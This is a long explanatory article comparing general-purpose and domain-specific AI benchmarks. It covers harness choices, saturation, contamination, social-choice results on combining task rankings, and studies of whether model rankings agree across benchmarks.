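# General-purpose and domain-specific AI benchmarks, and whether decentralised evaluation can reconcile them

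## What the two kinds of benchmark are for, and what can be decentralised

An AI benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI models. The word comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove in a fixed surface from which surveyors measured heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, customers consult them when they choose one, and the European Union's AI Act relies on them to help decide which models carry systemic risk.

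A general-purpose benchmark compares models across many subjects or abilities. A domain-specific benchmark draws its items from one field, language community, occupation or application, such as the review of commercial contracts. A high score on a broad test is weak evidence of how well a model will do in a particular law office. A narrow test is closer to the office's work, but few models have been tested on it, and its scores are hard to compare with other results. Some researchers hope to get both relevance and comparability through decentralised evaluation, in which many parties divide the testing under common rules.

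### From one question to a row in a table

The best-known broad benchmark is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) published as *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. One of its questions is how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer, out of four options, is that the crisis damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism.

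A language model receives a string of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Software called a harness turns each question into a prompt, sends it to the model and converts the output into a mark. For this question, the original MMLU harness writes a line announcing multiple-choice questions about US foreign policy, adds five solved examples, then gives the question with its lettered choices and ends on "Answer:". It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and awards the point if A, the correct answer, has the highest. The model's MMLU score is the share of the 14,079 test questions it gets right. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by such scores.

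Small choices in the harness can reverse a ranking. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the steps above after users noticed that Meta's Llama model scored far lower on the company's public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Three harnesses were in use for the same questions. The first compared the probabilities of only the four answer letters. The second took the model's most likely next token, so a model that would produce "Zygote" lost the point even if it gave the correct letter a higher probability than the other three. The third, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer. Llama-65b scored 0.636, 0.637 and 0.488 on the three harnesses, while Falcon-40b scored 0.558, 0.571 and 0.527, so Llama led on the first two and Falcon on the third. EleutherAI later changed its harness to match the original.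 Comparability, the extent to which scores can be compared given how each was produced, therefore depends on the software as well as the questions.

A suite is a set of benchmarks published and reported together. Models passed the human level on GLUE, a 2018 suite of language tasks, after about a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, after about another year. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes HELM, a suite built by a Stanford team that covers 42 scenarios, each a task in a given domain and language.

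HELM's main contribution was to run many models on the same tests in the same way. Before it, the average model had published results for 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, and the original papers for two prominent models, Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's, had no dataset in common. The Stanford team ran 30 models with the same prompts and raised the figure to 96%. It then ranked them by mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged over the core scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) examines this method. Combining several scores or rankings into one is called aggregation.

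### MMLU beside a contract-review test

MMLU spans 57 school and professional subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free sources online, including practice papers for professional examinations. Half a year later, Hendrycks and Burns also led the work on a narrow test, *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which contains 510 commercial contracts from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each of 41 clause types, such as a ban on transferring the contract to a third party, the model must mark the passages that matter to a lawyer or report that there are none.

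Far more models have been tested on general-purpose benchmarks than on domain-specific ones. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, which preserves results from the leaderboard that scored models on MMLU, has a results table of about 7,260 rows. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to update the results on CUAD, tested 19 models. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a study of how well models draft contract clauses, tested four.

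Domain-specific benchmarks, however, are closer to real work. One law question in MMLU concerns an encyclopedia salesman who ignores a warning sign, drives over a buried explosive charge and wants damages. Lawyers who review contracts don't answer questions like this, and Hendrycks and colleagues, writing about their own earlier benchmark, say that skill at multiple-choice legal questions "does not help lawyers with their job". Their objection is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. CUAD itself tests only whether a model can find clauses. The CUAD paper separates this from advising a client on the risks in those clauses, which depends on the client's industry, business model and appetite for risk. *ContractLaw*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, goes further than CUAD by having the model rewrite non-standard language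 in five types of contract.

Anyone can mark MMLU, since the correct answer to each question is a letter. Creating CUAD's key required law students with 70 to 100 hours of training each, three further annotators to verify every label, and experienced lawyers to check quality. When a model writes free text, no key can list every acceptable answer, so evaluators have used other models to mark it. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* used a panel of language models and had people check about a tenth of the outputs. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which introduces a model for Japanese law, had Claude Opus 5.5 mark each contract review against three to six points from the commentary of a lawyer-supervised committee, and only another expert could judge whether it applied those points well.

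The two kinds of benchmark also differ in where their costs fall. Liu and colleagues estimate that running GPT-4.1 on CUAD's test portion costs about $50, but producing the answers is far more expensive. CUAD values its labels at over $2 million, though it prices the work at $500 an hour, a lawyer's billing rate, when law students did most of it. The expense also continues after publication. The legal software company Harvey says that legal reviewers re-examine samples of the answer key for its *contract intelligence benchmark* as new results come in, and that it adds thousands of data points a month. With a broad suite, the expense comes from running it. Evaluating HELM's 30 models took $38,001 in fees to commercial providers and about 19,500 GPU hours.

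Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number. If $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ the fifth best and $n$ the number of items, they compute

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

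$R$ is the gap between the leading models' scores divided by an estimate of the noise in those scores, and $S$ approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test as long as MMLU, $R$ is about 0.49 and $S$ is about 0.78. That is above 0.7, Akhtar and colleagues' threshold for high saturation. They found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks above that threshold.

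The count is less certain than it looks. The formula divides by $\sqrt{n}$, where standard sampling theory would divide by $n$, because the team did not want a few very large tests to dominate. Dividing by $n$ makes the two-point gap in the example more than five times the noise, and $S$ almost zero. It leaves the 60 benchmarks in largely the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band. The index can also be high when the leading models all do equally badly. A more reliable finding is that older tests and tests with fewer items tend to saturate more. If a test is valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task.

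MMLU scores have risen most of the way to expert level. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and by 2024 Claude 3 Opus reached 84.6%, against a rough estimate of 89.8% for human experts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judges text-only, easily graded questions obsolete in *rip classic benchmarks* and expects their replacements to take more time and money. CUAD has remained difficult for longer. The best result in *ContractEval* was an F1 score of 0.644, where F1 combines the share of flagged clauses that were relevant with the share of relevant clauses that were flagged, and 1 is perfect. But the models tested were from mid-2025, several generations behind today's, and so few people rerun CUAD that it could be out of date without anyone noticing.

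Benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that test items or answers appear in a model's training data. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. MMLU's questions were on the open web before they became a benchmark. Narrow benchmarks are also vulnerable when their items are public, as CUAD's contracts and labels are. Epoch AI requires visitors to its answer logs to prove they are human, so that programs collecting training text do not pick up the items. Keeping a test private guards against contamination but may not delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues saw no clear difference between public and private tests, although only four of their 60 were private, so they were unlikely to detect a modest benefit.

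### Fixed tests and changing practice

If two models face the same items under the same settings, a difference in score comes from the models. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) places this principle at the root of benchmarking. When conditions vary, a difference in score can't be attributed to the models alone. Google announced Gemini Ultra with an MMLU score of 90.04% and compared it with GPT-4's 86.4%. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) points out that Google had used a more elaborate prompting method for its own model. With the standard five examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. When Mai and Liang ran a range of models under near-identical prompts, the scores differed from those the developers had reported by up to five percentage points.

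Practice, however, differs between companies and changes over time. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested models on checking non-disclosure agreements against one company's playbook, its internal list of acceptable terms. The test pairs 95 guidelines with five agreements, and the company's legal team verified all 475 verdicts. Under one rule, a clause fails if it allows more than ten days to confirm an oral disclosure in writing. Another company might accept thirty days, so a shared answer key could not give one right answer for both. Playbooks also change often, so the researchers ruled out methods that need labelled examples for each rule.

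Comparing models requires items, answers and settings that stay the same for everyone. To predict how a model will do in a given workplace, the items and answers must instead reflect practice there, which varies between workplaces and changes over time. A single set of items can do both only where practice is uniform and stable.

One argument for broad tests is that scores are highly correlated, even across subjects that seem to have little in common. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes how the group merges many scores into one index of capability and uses it to detect whether progress has sped up, which no local test could do. A broad score also lets buyers with no test of their own rule out the weakest candidates first.

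A general benchmark cannot pick the best model for a particular task, a limit that Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?* stresses, and this is the strongest argument for domain-specific benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was one of the two strongest models on CUAD in *ContractEval*. In *PolicyGuard*, when it was given the company's guidelines and agreements and only prompted for a verdict, it was right 76% of the time, while a reviewer who approved every clause unread would have been right 87% of the time. Inside the checking software that Malik and colleagues built, it reached 93%. The company could not have learned either result from a general ranking of models.

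### Five jobs that can be shared out separately

Evaluation consists of five jobs, and each can be in one pair of hands or many.

| Job | One body does it | Many bodies do it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the items | One team compiles the whole test, as with MMLU | Each firm or profession writes items from its own practice |
| Holding the items and answers | One organisation keeps the only complete copy | Each hospital or firm keeps its own documents |
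| Running the models | Stanford puts every model through HELM | Each developer tests its own model |
| Reporting the results | One leaderboard publishes every score | Developers, academics and users each publish theirs |
| Combining the results | One formula, such as mean win rate, yields one ranking | Each reader weights the tests to suit a purpose |

Decentralised evaluation means that no single body does all five jobs. Even MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard meets this definition, since a university team compiled the questions, EleutherAI supplied the harness and Hugging Face ran the models on its own computers. The term is therefore informative only when it specifies which job is decentralised. For BIG-bench, a large suite of language tasks, volunteers at many institutions wrote the tasks and a single project collected them. According to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers working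 on evaluation practice, Community Evals, which Hugging Face launched in February 2026, decentralises the reporting of scores. Neither depends on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that none can alter it unnoticed, although some proposals for decentralised evaluation do use one.

The benefits and risks of decentralising a benchmark depend on whether the writing, holding or running of the tests is shared out. Sharing out the writing brings in local knowledge. Confidentiality often means that the tests must be held locally too. For example, one of the five agreements in *PolicyGuard* could not leave the company, so the researchers had to drop it when they compared their system with an outside product. Sharing out the running makes it affordable to test more models, but risks repeating the Llama and Falcon reversal. A broad suite can also include narrow tests. *Pitfalls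 of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, alongside MMLU among the ten scenarios in HELM's lighter version. How such a suite combines its scores matters, because an average over ten tests can hide the one result that a law firm needs.

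## Mathematical results on combining many tests into one ranking

Averaging is one rule for turning a table of test results into a ranking, and another rule can put a different model first. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, deals with the same problem, since an election also combines many rankings into one. Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theory to AI benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They treat each task as a voter, each model as a candidate, and the ranking of models on a task as a ballot.

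### Averages and win rates

Zhang and Hardt distinguish cardinal aggregation, which combines the models' scores, usually by averaging them, from ordinal aggregation, which uses only the order of the models on each task. HELM's mean win rate is ordinal, so beating another model by thirty points on a task counts no more than beating it by one.

Suppose model X scores 90%, 80% and 80% on three tasks, and model Y scores 40%, 82% and 82%. X has the higher average, 83% against 68%, but Y has the higher win rate because it wins two of the three tasks. An average lets one wide gap outweigh several narrow ones. That makes sense if a point is worth the same on every task, but a ten-point gain may be easy on one test and nearly impossible on another. A win rate does not assume that points are worth the same across tasks, but it ignores the size of the gaps, and a buyer might care more about X's fifty-point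 lead than about Y's two-point leads.

Stanford CRFM also used a mean score in *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard built from seven Arabic-language benchmarks. Different rules for combining scores can produce different rankings when the benchmarks rank the models differently, but the choice of rule hardly affects first place here. A model from Arabic.AI, the company that helped to produce the leaderboard, had the highest mean and the highest score on six of the seven benchmarks.

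### Arrow's theorem and a nine-task example

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for ordinal benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. Their conditions are:

- There is no dictator, meaning no task whose order always becomes the overall order whatever happens on the other tasks.
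- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall (Pareto efficiency).
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, so a third model cannot change it by entering or leaving (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- The rule produces a ranking for every combination of task results that could logically occur (universality).

No ordinal rule meets all four conditions. Mean win rate meets the dictator and Pareto conditions and always produces a ranking, so it must violate independence. Zhang and Hardt show how in an example with nine tasks.

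| Number of tasks | Order of the three models, best first | Order after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, model 1 has ten wins, beating model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four. Model 2 also has ten wins, three against model 1 and seven against model 3. Model 3 has seven wins. Zhang and Hardt divide each model's wins by the number of tasks times the number of models (9 × 3 = 27), so the win rates are 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27, and models 1 and 2 tie for first place.

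Then model 4 is added. Model 1 beats it on six tasks and rises to 16 wins out of 36, while model 2 beats it on all nine and rises to 19. (The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, but this error doesn't affect the order.) Model 2 now leads alone, although the order of the first three models on each task hasn't changed.

The tie would have broken the other way if the newcomer had been a slightly weaker copy of model 1 that finished directly below it on every task. Model 1 would have gained nine wins and model 2 only three, for a final result of 19/36 against 13/36. On an open leaderboard, a developer could arrange this by submitting a second version of its own model.

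Pairwise majority compares models two at a time and places one above the other if it wins on more tasks. Unlike win rate, it satisfies independence, because the comparison of two models uses no information about a third. But it fails universality, because it does not always produce a ranking. On the original nine tasks, model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four. These results form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle, so the three models cannot be ranked by this rule.

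Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages, because they use the models' scores and not just their order. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But averaging requires the scores on different tasks to share a common scale, and no one can establish that from the scores alone.

### How much disagreement costs

The theorem establishes that trouble is possible without indicating how much of it to expect. Zhang and Hardt therefore define two quantities that they can measure on real suites. The first is diversity, the extent to which the tasks disagree about the order of the models. For $n$ tasks and $m$ models, they add up each model's ranks over all tasks, take the squared deviation of each sum from the mean of the sums, and call the total of these squares $\Sigma$. Then

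$$W = 1-\frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3-m)}.$$

If all tasks give the same order, the rank sums are as far apart as possible and $W$ is 0. If the tasks rank models at random, the sums are close together and $W$ approaches 1. In the nine-task example, the three rank sums are 17, 17 and 20, with a mean of 18, so $\Sigma$ is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. This makes $W$ equal to 1 − 72/1944, or about 0.96, which means the tasks' rankings differ almost as much as possible.

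The second quantity is sensitivity, the largest change in the ranking that an irrelevant alteration can cause. For win rates, the alteration is adding more models. Zhang and Hardt rank the top fifth of a leaderboard, then search the remaining models for the group that, when added, reorders that top fifth the most.

For averages, the alteration is noise in the answer key. Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones pulls every model's score towards the level of guessing. The models keep their order on the task, but the gaps between them shrink, which in effect reduces the task's weight in the average. If the first task in the example of models X and Y has four answer options and noise replaces 95% of its labels, X's expected score on it falls from 90% to about 28%, and Y's from 40% to about 26%. X still leads on that task, but by too little to offset Y's small leads on the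 other two, so Y now has the higher average.

Zhang and Hardt measure sensitivity as the share of model pairs that change order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. They also report the largest change in any single model's rank, as a fraction of the number of models ranked. Their figures for three of the suites that rank by averages are as follows.

| Suite | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Longest move |
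|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of similar language tasks. The Open LLM Leaderboard combined six benchmarks on subjects as different as common sense, mathematics and truthfulness. Changing the benchmarks' relative weights could reverse the order of more than half of the pairs among its top 100 models.

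Across all seven suites that use averages, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and 0.77 with the longest move. Across eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt conclude that there is a trade-off between diverse tasks and a stable ranking. Their group also released *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a software package that the maintainers of a suite can use to compute both quantities.

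At one end of this trade-off, where every task ranks the models in the same order, it follows logically that no change of weights and no new model can alter that order. How quickly stability declines as tasks begin to disagree is an empirical question, and the evidence is limited. The sensitivity figures are worst cases, found by an optimisation procedure that kept as little as about 1% of a task's labels. No maintainer would call such a change irrelevant in practice. Milder noise does less damage, but with half of the labels intact on every task, 13% of the pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still change order, and one model could move by 45% of the table.

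The eleven win-rate benchmarks also provide less evidence than their number suggests, since three come from HELM and test the same 67 models, and seven come from a companion project on image generators and test the same 26. The top fifth of 26 models is about five, so a "longest move" of 0.5 is a shift of two places. The language models were from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, with none newer than spring 2024, and the figures could differ for current ones. GLUE's tasks largely agree, but one of its 87 models could still move about 62 places, so low diversity protects the ranking as a whole better than it protects any one model's position.

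Zhang and Hardt randomly divided the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 20 groups, treated each group as a task, and ranked 112 image models by their average score across the tasks. Only an artificial benchmark made of one task copied 100 times gave a more stable ranking. Adding tests does not make a ranking less stable when the tests measure the same thing.

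### Disagreement with a pattern

Arrow's universality condition requires a rule to handle any possible results, but real results are not arbitrary. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) build their reply on this point in *Beyond Arrow*. They also use different voters, namely the metrics within a single test. A suite such as HELM records how fast a model answers, how long its answers are and how accurate they are, and each metric gives its own ranking of the models. The paper examines when these rankings can yield an agreed one.

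They first confirm that the problems occur in practice, using results from HELM's run of MMLU on about two dozen models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. This is the same kind of cycle as in the nine-task example. They find at least one such cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The count is generous because they checked every group of three models on every three of six metrics, up to about 30,000 combinations per subject, and counted a subject if any combination formed a cycle.

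They also tested whether adding a model changes the order of the others. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one pair of the original 15 changed order. On world history, the added model was Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped one place on speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place, and Claude fell from third overall to fifth.

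Voting theorists have known since the 1940s that such problems disappear if the ballots follow certain patterns. The best known is single-peakedness. Ballots are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged in a single line, the same for all voters, so that each voter ranks candidates lower the further they are from the voter's favourite on either side. Voters choosing between a low, a medium and a high tax rate usually fit this pattern, because hardly anyone ranks the medium rate last, whether they prefer low or high taxes.

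With three candidates, the ballots are single-peaked exactly when there is a candidate whom nobody ranks last. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU's questions on human ageing.

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 preview | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

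A different model is best on each of the three metrics, but the June version of GPT-4 is never worst. The metrics' rankings are therefore single-peaked when the models are placed on a line with the June version between the more accurate preview and the faster GPT-3.5. Pairwise majority ranks the June version first, because it beats each of the others on two metrics, and GPT-3.5 second, because it beats the preview on speed and brevity. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority never produces a cycle when the number of voters (here, the metrics) is odd and their ballots are single-peaked. It then meets all of Arrow's conditions except universality.

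These three metrics have a diversity of 0.89 by Zhang and Hardt's formula, not far below the 0.96 of the nine tasks. Only the tasks produce a cycle, because each of the three models comes last on at least one of them. Whether a coherent ranking exists therefore depends on the pattern of disagreement as well as the amount.

Gordienko and colleagues consider two other patterns that are sufficient for a ranking. Results are group-separable if any set of models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks one group entirely above the other, even if metrics differ on which group is higher. Majority voting then produces a ranking if the number of metrics is odd. The second pattern, distance restriction, guarantees a ranking in its strict form, where no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

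Pairing 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics gives 3,486 settings in which to check how often the patterns occur. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings (41%), group-separability in 1,208 and the distance restriction in 461. At least one of the three held in all 57 subjects in 46.5% of settings.

How encouraging this is depends on which metrics and how many models each setting included. Four of the six metrics were variants of accuracy that differ only in how strictly an answer must match the key. Single-peakedness held throughout in 411 of the 415 settings that used only these metrics, but in only a third of those that included speed or length. Most of the sets also had only three to five models, and small sets are often single-peaked by chance. Three metrics that ranked three models at random would give single-peaked results 78% of the time, against 93% in the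 actual data. With nine models, the results were single-peaked in 23% of cases, far more than the 0.004% expected by chance, so the structure is real but absent in most cases of that size.

The patterns guarantee a coherent ranking, but one can exist without them. Over all settings and subjects, pairwise majority produced a coherent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random orders. When the patterns are absent, the team recommends checking the majority comparisons directly for cycles. Even if there is a cycle, one model may still beat every other. If none does, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it can serve as a shortlist. The team tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, comparing seven older machine-learning methods on accuracy and two measures of computing time. None of the datasets was single-peaked and only four were group-separable,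 yet 40 had a coherent majority ranking. Another 21 had one method that beat all the rest, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed a shortlist.

*Beyond Arrow* only partially answers Zhang and Hardt. Its theorems concern several metrics on one test, and for MMLU they yield 57 separate rankings, one per subject. Gordienko and colleagues merge these by choosing a ranking that is typical of the 57, much as a median is typical of a set of numbers. The theorems' guarantees do not cover this merging step, which would also be needed to reconcile a clinical test, a legal test and a coding test. The framework would allow tasks to replace metrics, but Gordienko and colleagues did not measure how often the results of different tasks are single-peaked.

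### What follows for a suite that anyone may extend

A single team that compiles a suite can check its results for these patterns before publishing a ranking. If outsiders can add tests and models, the check holds only until the next addition. Additions also make the patterns rarer. In the HELM data, single-peaked results fell from 77% of cases with three metrics to 39% with six, partly because every set of five or six metrics included speed or length. The organisers of a suite that accepts any test have to assume something close to universality, because they cannot know what rankings future tests will produce.

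If all tests count equally, a profession that contributes ten tests has ten times as much influence on the combined ranking as a profession that contributes one, even if all ten measure the same thing. If models are ranked by mean win rate, adding a new model can also change the order of the existing ones.

Win rate is hard to cheat, though, which is an advantage for an open suite. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to move it to the top of a ranking. They assumed that training on a task makes the model the best on that task and changes nothing else. They repeated the calculation for each model on a leaderboard and reported the median. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult tasks on which the Open LLM Leaderboard had tested 4,507 models, the median was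 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the average score and 12 under pairwise majority. On MMLU's 57 subjects, it was 44.5 under win rate and 16 under the average. A likely reason is that the leading model beats nearly all its rivals on nearly every task, so a model trained on the tasks has to do the same to overtake it on win rate.

These medians describe the typical model, and a model already near the top would need fewer tasks. The calculation also holds the list of competitors fixed, so it leaves out the trick of entering a weaker copy of a model. *Beyond Arrow* recommends pairwise majority because new models cannot change how it ranks the existing ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, a model needs about half as many contaminated tasks under pairwise majority as under win rate. The risk of contamination therefore gives organisers a reason to prefer win rate, even though the risk of strategic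 entries is a reason to avoid it.

There are three ways to escape the difficulty, and each gives something up.

Organisers can restrict the tests to those with compatible rankings. Within one field, this may lose little information. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark of how well models build interactive data dashboards, ranked eight models on 120 tasks, and three aggregation rules produced the same order. Giving each topic equal weight swapped only two models, whose scores already overlapped. Leaving out any one topic reversed at most two of the 28 pairs of models. If one factor explains most of the differences between models, as some statistical work suggests, then many tests from different fields will also have compatible rankings. But the restriction excludes tests whose rankings conflict with the rest, and those are the tests from which a buyer learns something new, as with the non-disclosure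 agreements in *PolicyGuard*.

A second possibility is to publish all the scores and let each user set the weights. From the same table, a hospital can then give most weight to clinical tests and a law firm to contract tests. Noise in the answer key has the same effect as a change of weights, so the sensitivity that Zhang and Hardt measure for averages shows how far the ranking depends on weights. This dependence is a defect in a ranking meant to hold for everyone, but a user with particular needs would want it. Weights are also compatible with majority voting. Gordienko and colleagues note that counting a metric several times does not change single-peaked and group-separable results. In the formal logic example, a user who counts accuracy three times and the other two metrics once each gets a clear ranking with GPT-4 first, but only because accuracy then outvotes the other two combined.

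When users choose their own weights, they no longer have a common ranking to cite, and many have no basis for choosing. Sellers can also pick weights that flatter their products. The search that Zhang and Hardt ran to find the most disruptive weights would work equally well for this purpose, and a diverse suite offers many opportunities to find such weights. Buyers can protect themselves by fixing their weights before they see the scores. With a shared weighted average, such as the one in PeerBench, a prototype for testing by many parties, whoever sets the rules chooses the weights.

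Organisers can also choose not to publish an overall ranking. Arrow's theorem then doesn't apply, because nothing is being combined. They can still safely publish some comparisons. In the nine-task example, model 2 beats model 4 on every task, so it stays ahead under any set of weights and whatever other models enter, until someone adds a test on which it loses. Naming a shortlist, or a single model that beats each of the others, is a somewhat stronger claim. With accuracy, speed and brevity as the metrics, such a single model existed in 84% of the cases that Gordienko and colleagues examined on MMLU. Without an overall ranking, however, readers who want a winner will compute their own average from the table, probably with equal weights and without realising that equal weighting is a choice.

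A public table with user-set weights is the best compromise for a suite with many contributors. It keeps the local tests that a restriction would exclude, and helps buyers more than a table alone. But all these results assume that every model has a score on every test, and that all the scores on a given test come from the same procedure. Even with data from organised leaderboards, Zhang and Hardt had to drop benchmarks with many missing results and estimate some missing values in others. When hospitals and law firms each test only the few models they are considering, most of the table will be empty, and no aggregation rule can supply the missing scores.

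## Statistical studies of whether model rankings agree across benchmarks

The empty cells in such a table would matter less if a model's results on broad tests predicted the missing ones. A hospital could then estimate a model's place on a medical test from a general leaderboard. Whether this works depends on how closely the rankings from different benchmarks agree, which researchers often measure with Kendall's τ (tau). They compare every pair of models, counting the pairs that both tests put in the same order ($C$) and those that the tests put in opposite orders ($D$). Leaving ties aside,

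$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for exactly opposite rankings. The share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.5 means three pairs out of four are in the same order.

### Why rankings may carry over when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, who worked with Zhang on the voting analysis, argues in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks produce reliable rankings but unreliable scores. The evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the larger ImageNet, and their order on ImageNet carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot from noisy web data, designing it to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they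 trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Accuracy figures don't carry over the way rankings do, even between similar datasets. This is probably because new pictures make the test harder or easier for all models, which changes their scores but not their ranking.

A buyer can use a ranking to find the best model, but not to judge whether that model is good enough. In *PolicyGuard*, for example, GPT-4.1 with prompting alone did worse than approving every clause without reading it, and no ranking of models would have shown this.

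Hardt does not think that the stability of model rankings in the ImageNet years extends to the suites that developers now use for language models. One reason is that it is difficult to combine many tasks into one ranking. Another is that language models differ in how well their training prepares them for a given test. Image models all trained on the same images, which were supplied with each dataset. Language models train on huge collections of text that differ between developers, and one model's training text may include thousands of exercises like those in the test. This differs from contamination because the training text need not include the test items themselves. Hardt compares it to a weaker student who crammed for an exam outscoring a better student who did not.

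Hardt believes that benchmarks are broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). If model rankings disagree across benchmarks because the models were prepared unequally, giving every model the same preparation should make the rankings agree.

### Giving every model the same training first

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this idea on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They first tested each model as its developer had released it, which they call direct evaluation. They then fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, continuing its training on solved examples of the same kind as the test items, and tested it again.

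The team trained every model on the same examples five times over. They tried three learning rates, which set how much the model changes at each step, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. To save computing, they adjusted only a small part of each model. Keeping one version per model and benchmark left them with 1,464 fine-tuned models.

The models came from six families whose weights are public, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They ranged in size from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, natural science, mathematics and medicine, mostly through multiple-choice questions.

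Under direct evaluation, the average τ across the 276 pairs of benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, which corresponds to 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs.

Fine-tuning raised the average τ between Natural Questions Open, which has models write answers to factual questions, and the other benchmarks from 0.23 to 0.74. Under direct evaluation, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 ranked about 50th out of 61, just behind a version of GPT-2 with 335 million parameters. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 ranked about 14th and GPT-2 about 57th. Qwen1.5 could probably already answer many of the questions before fine-tuning, but not in the form that the marking required.

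Medicine is the only professional field among the six categories, and its benchmarks are two sets of exam questions, MedMCQA and HeadQA. The table gives their average agreement with the other categories and with each other.

| Medical tests compared with | τ for models as released | τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Question answering | 0.64 | 0.81 |
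| Common sense | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Each other | 0.62 | 0.80 |

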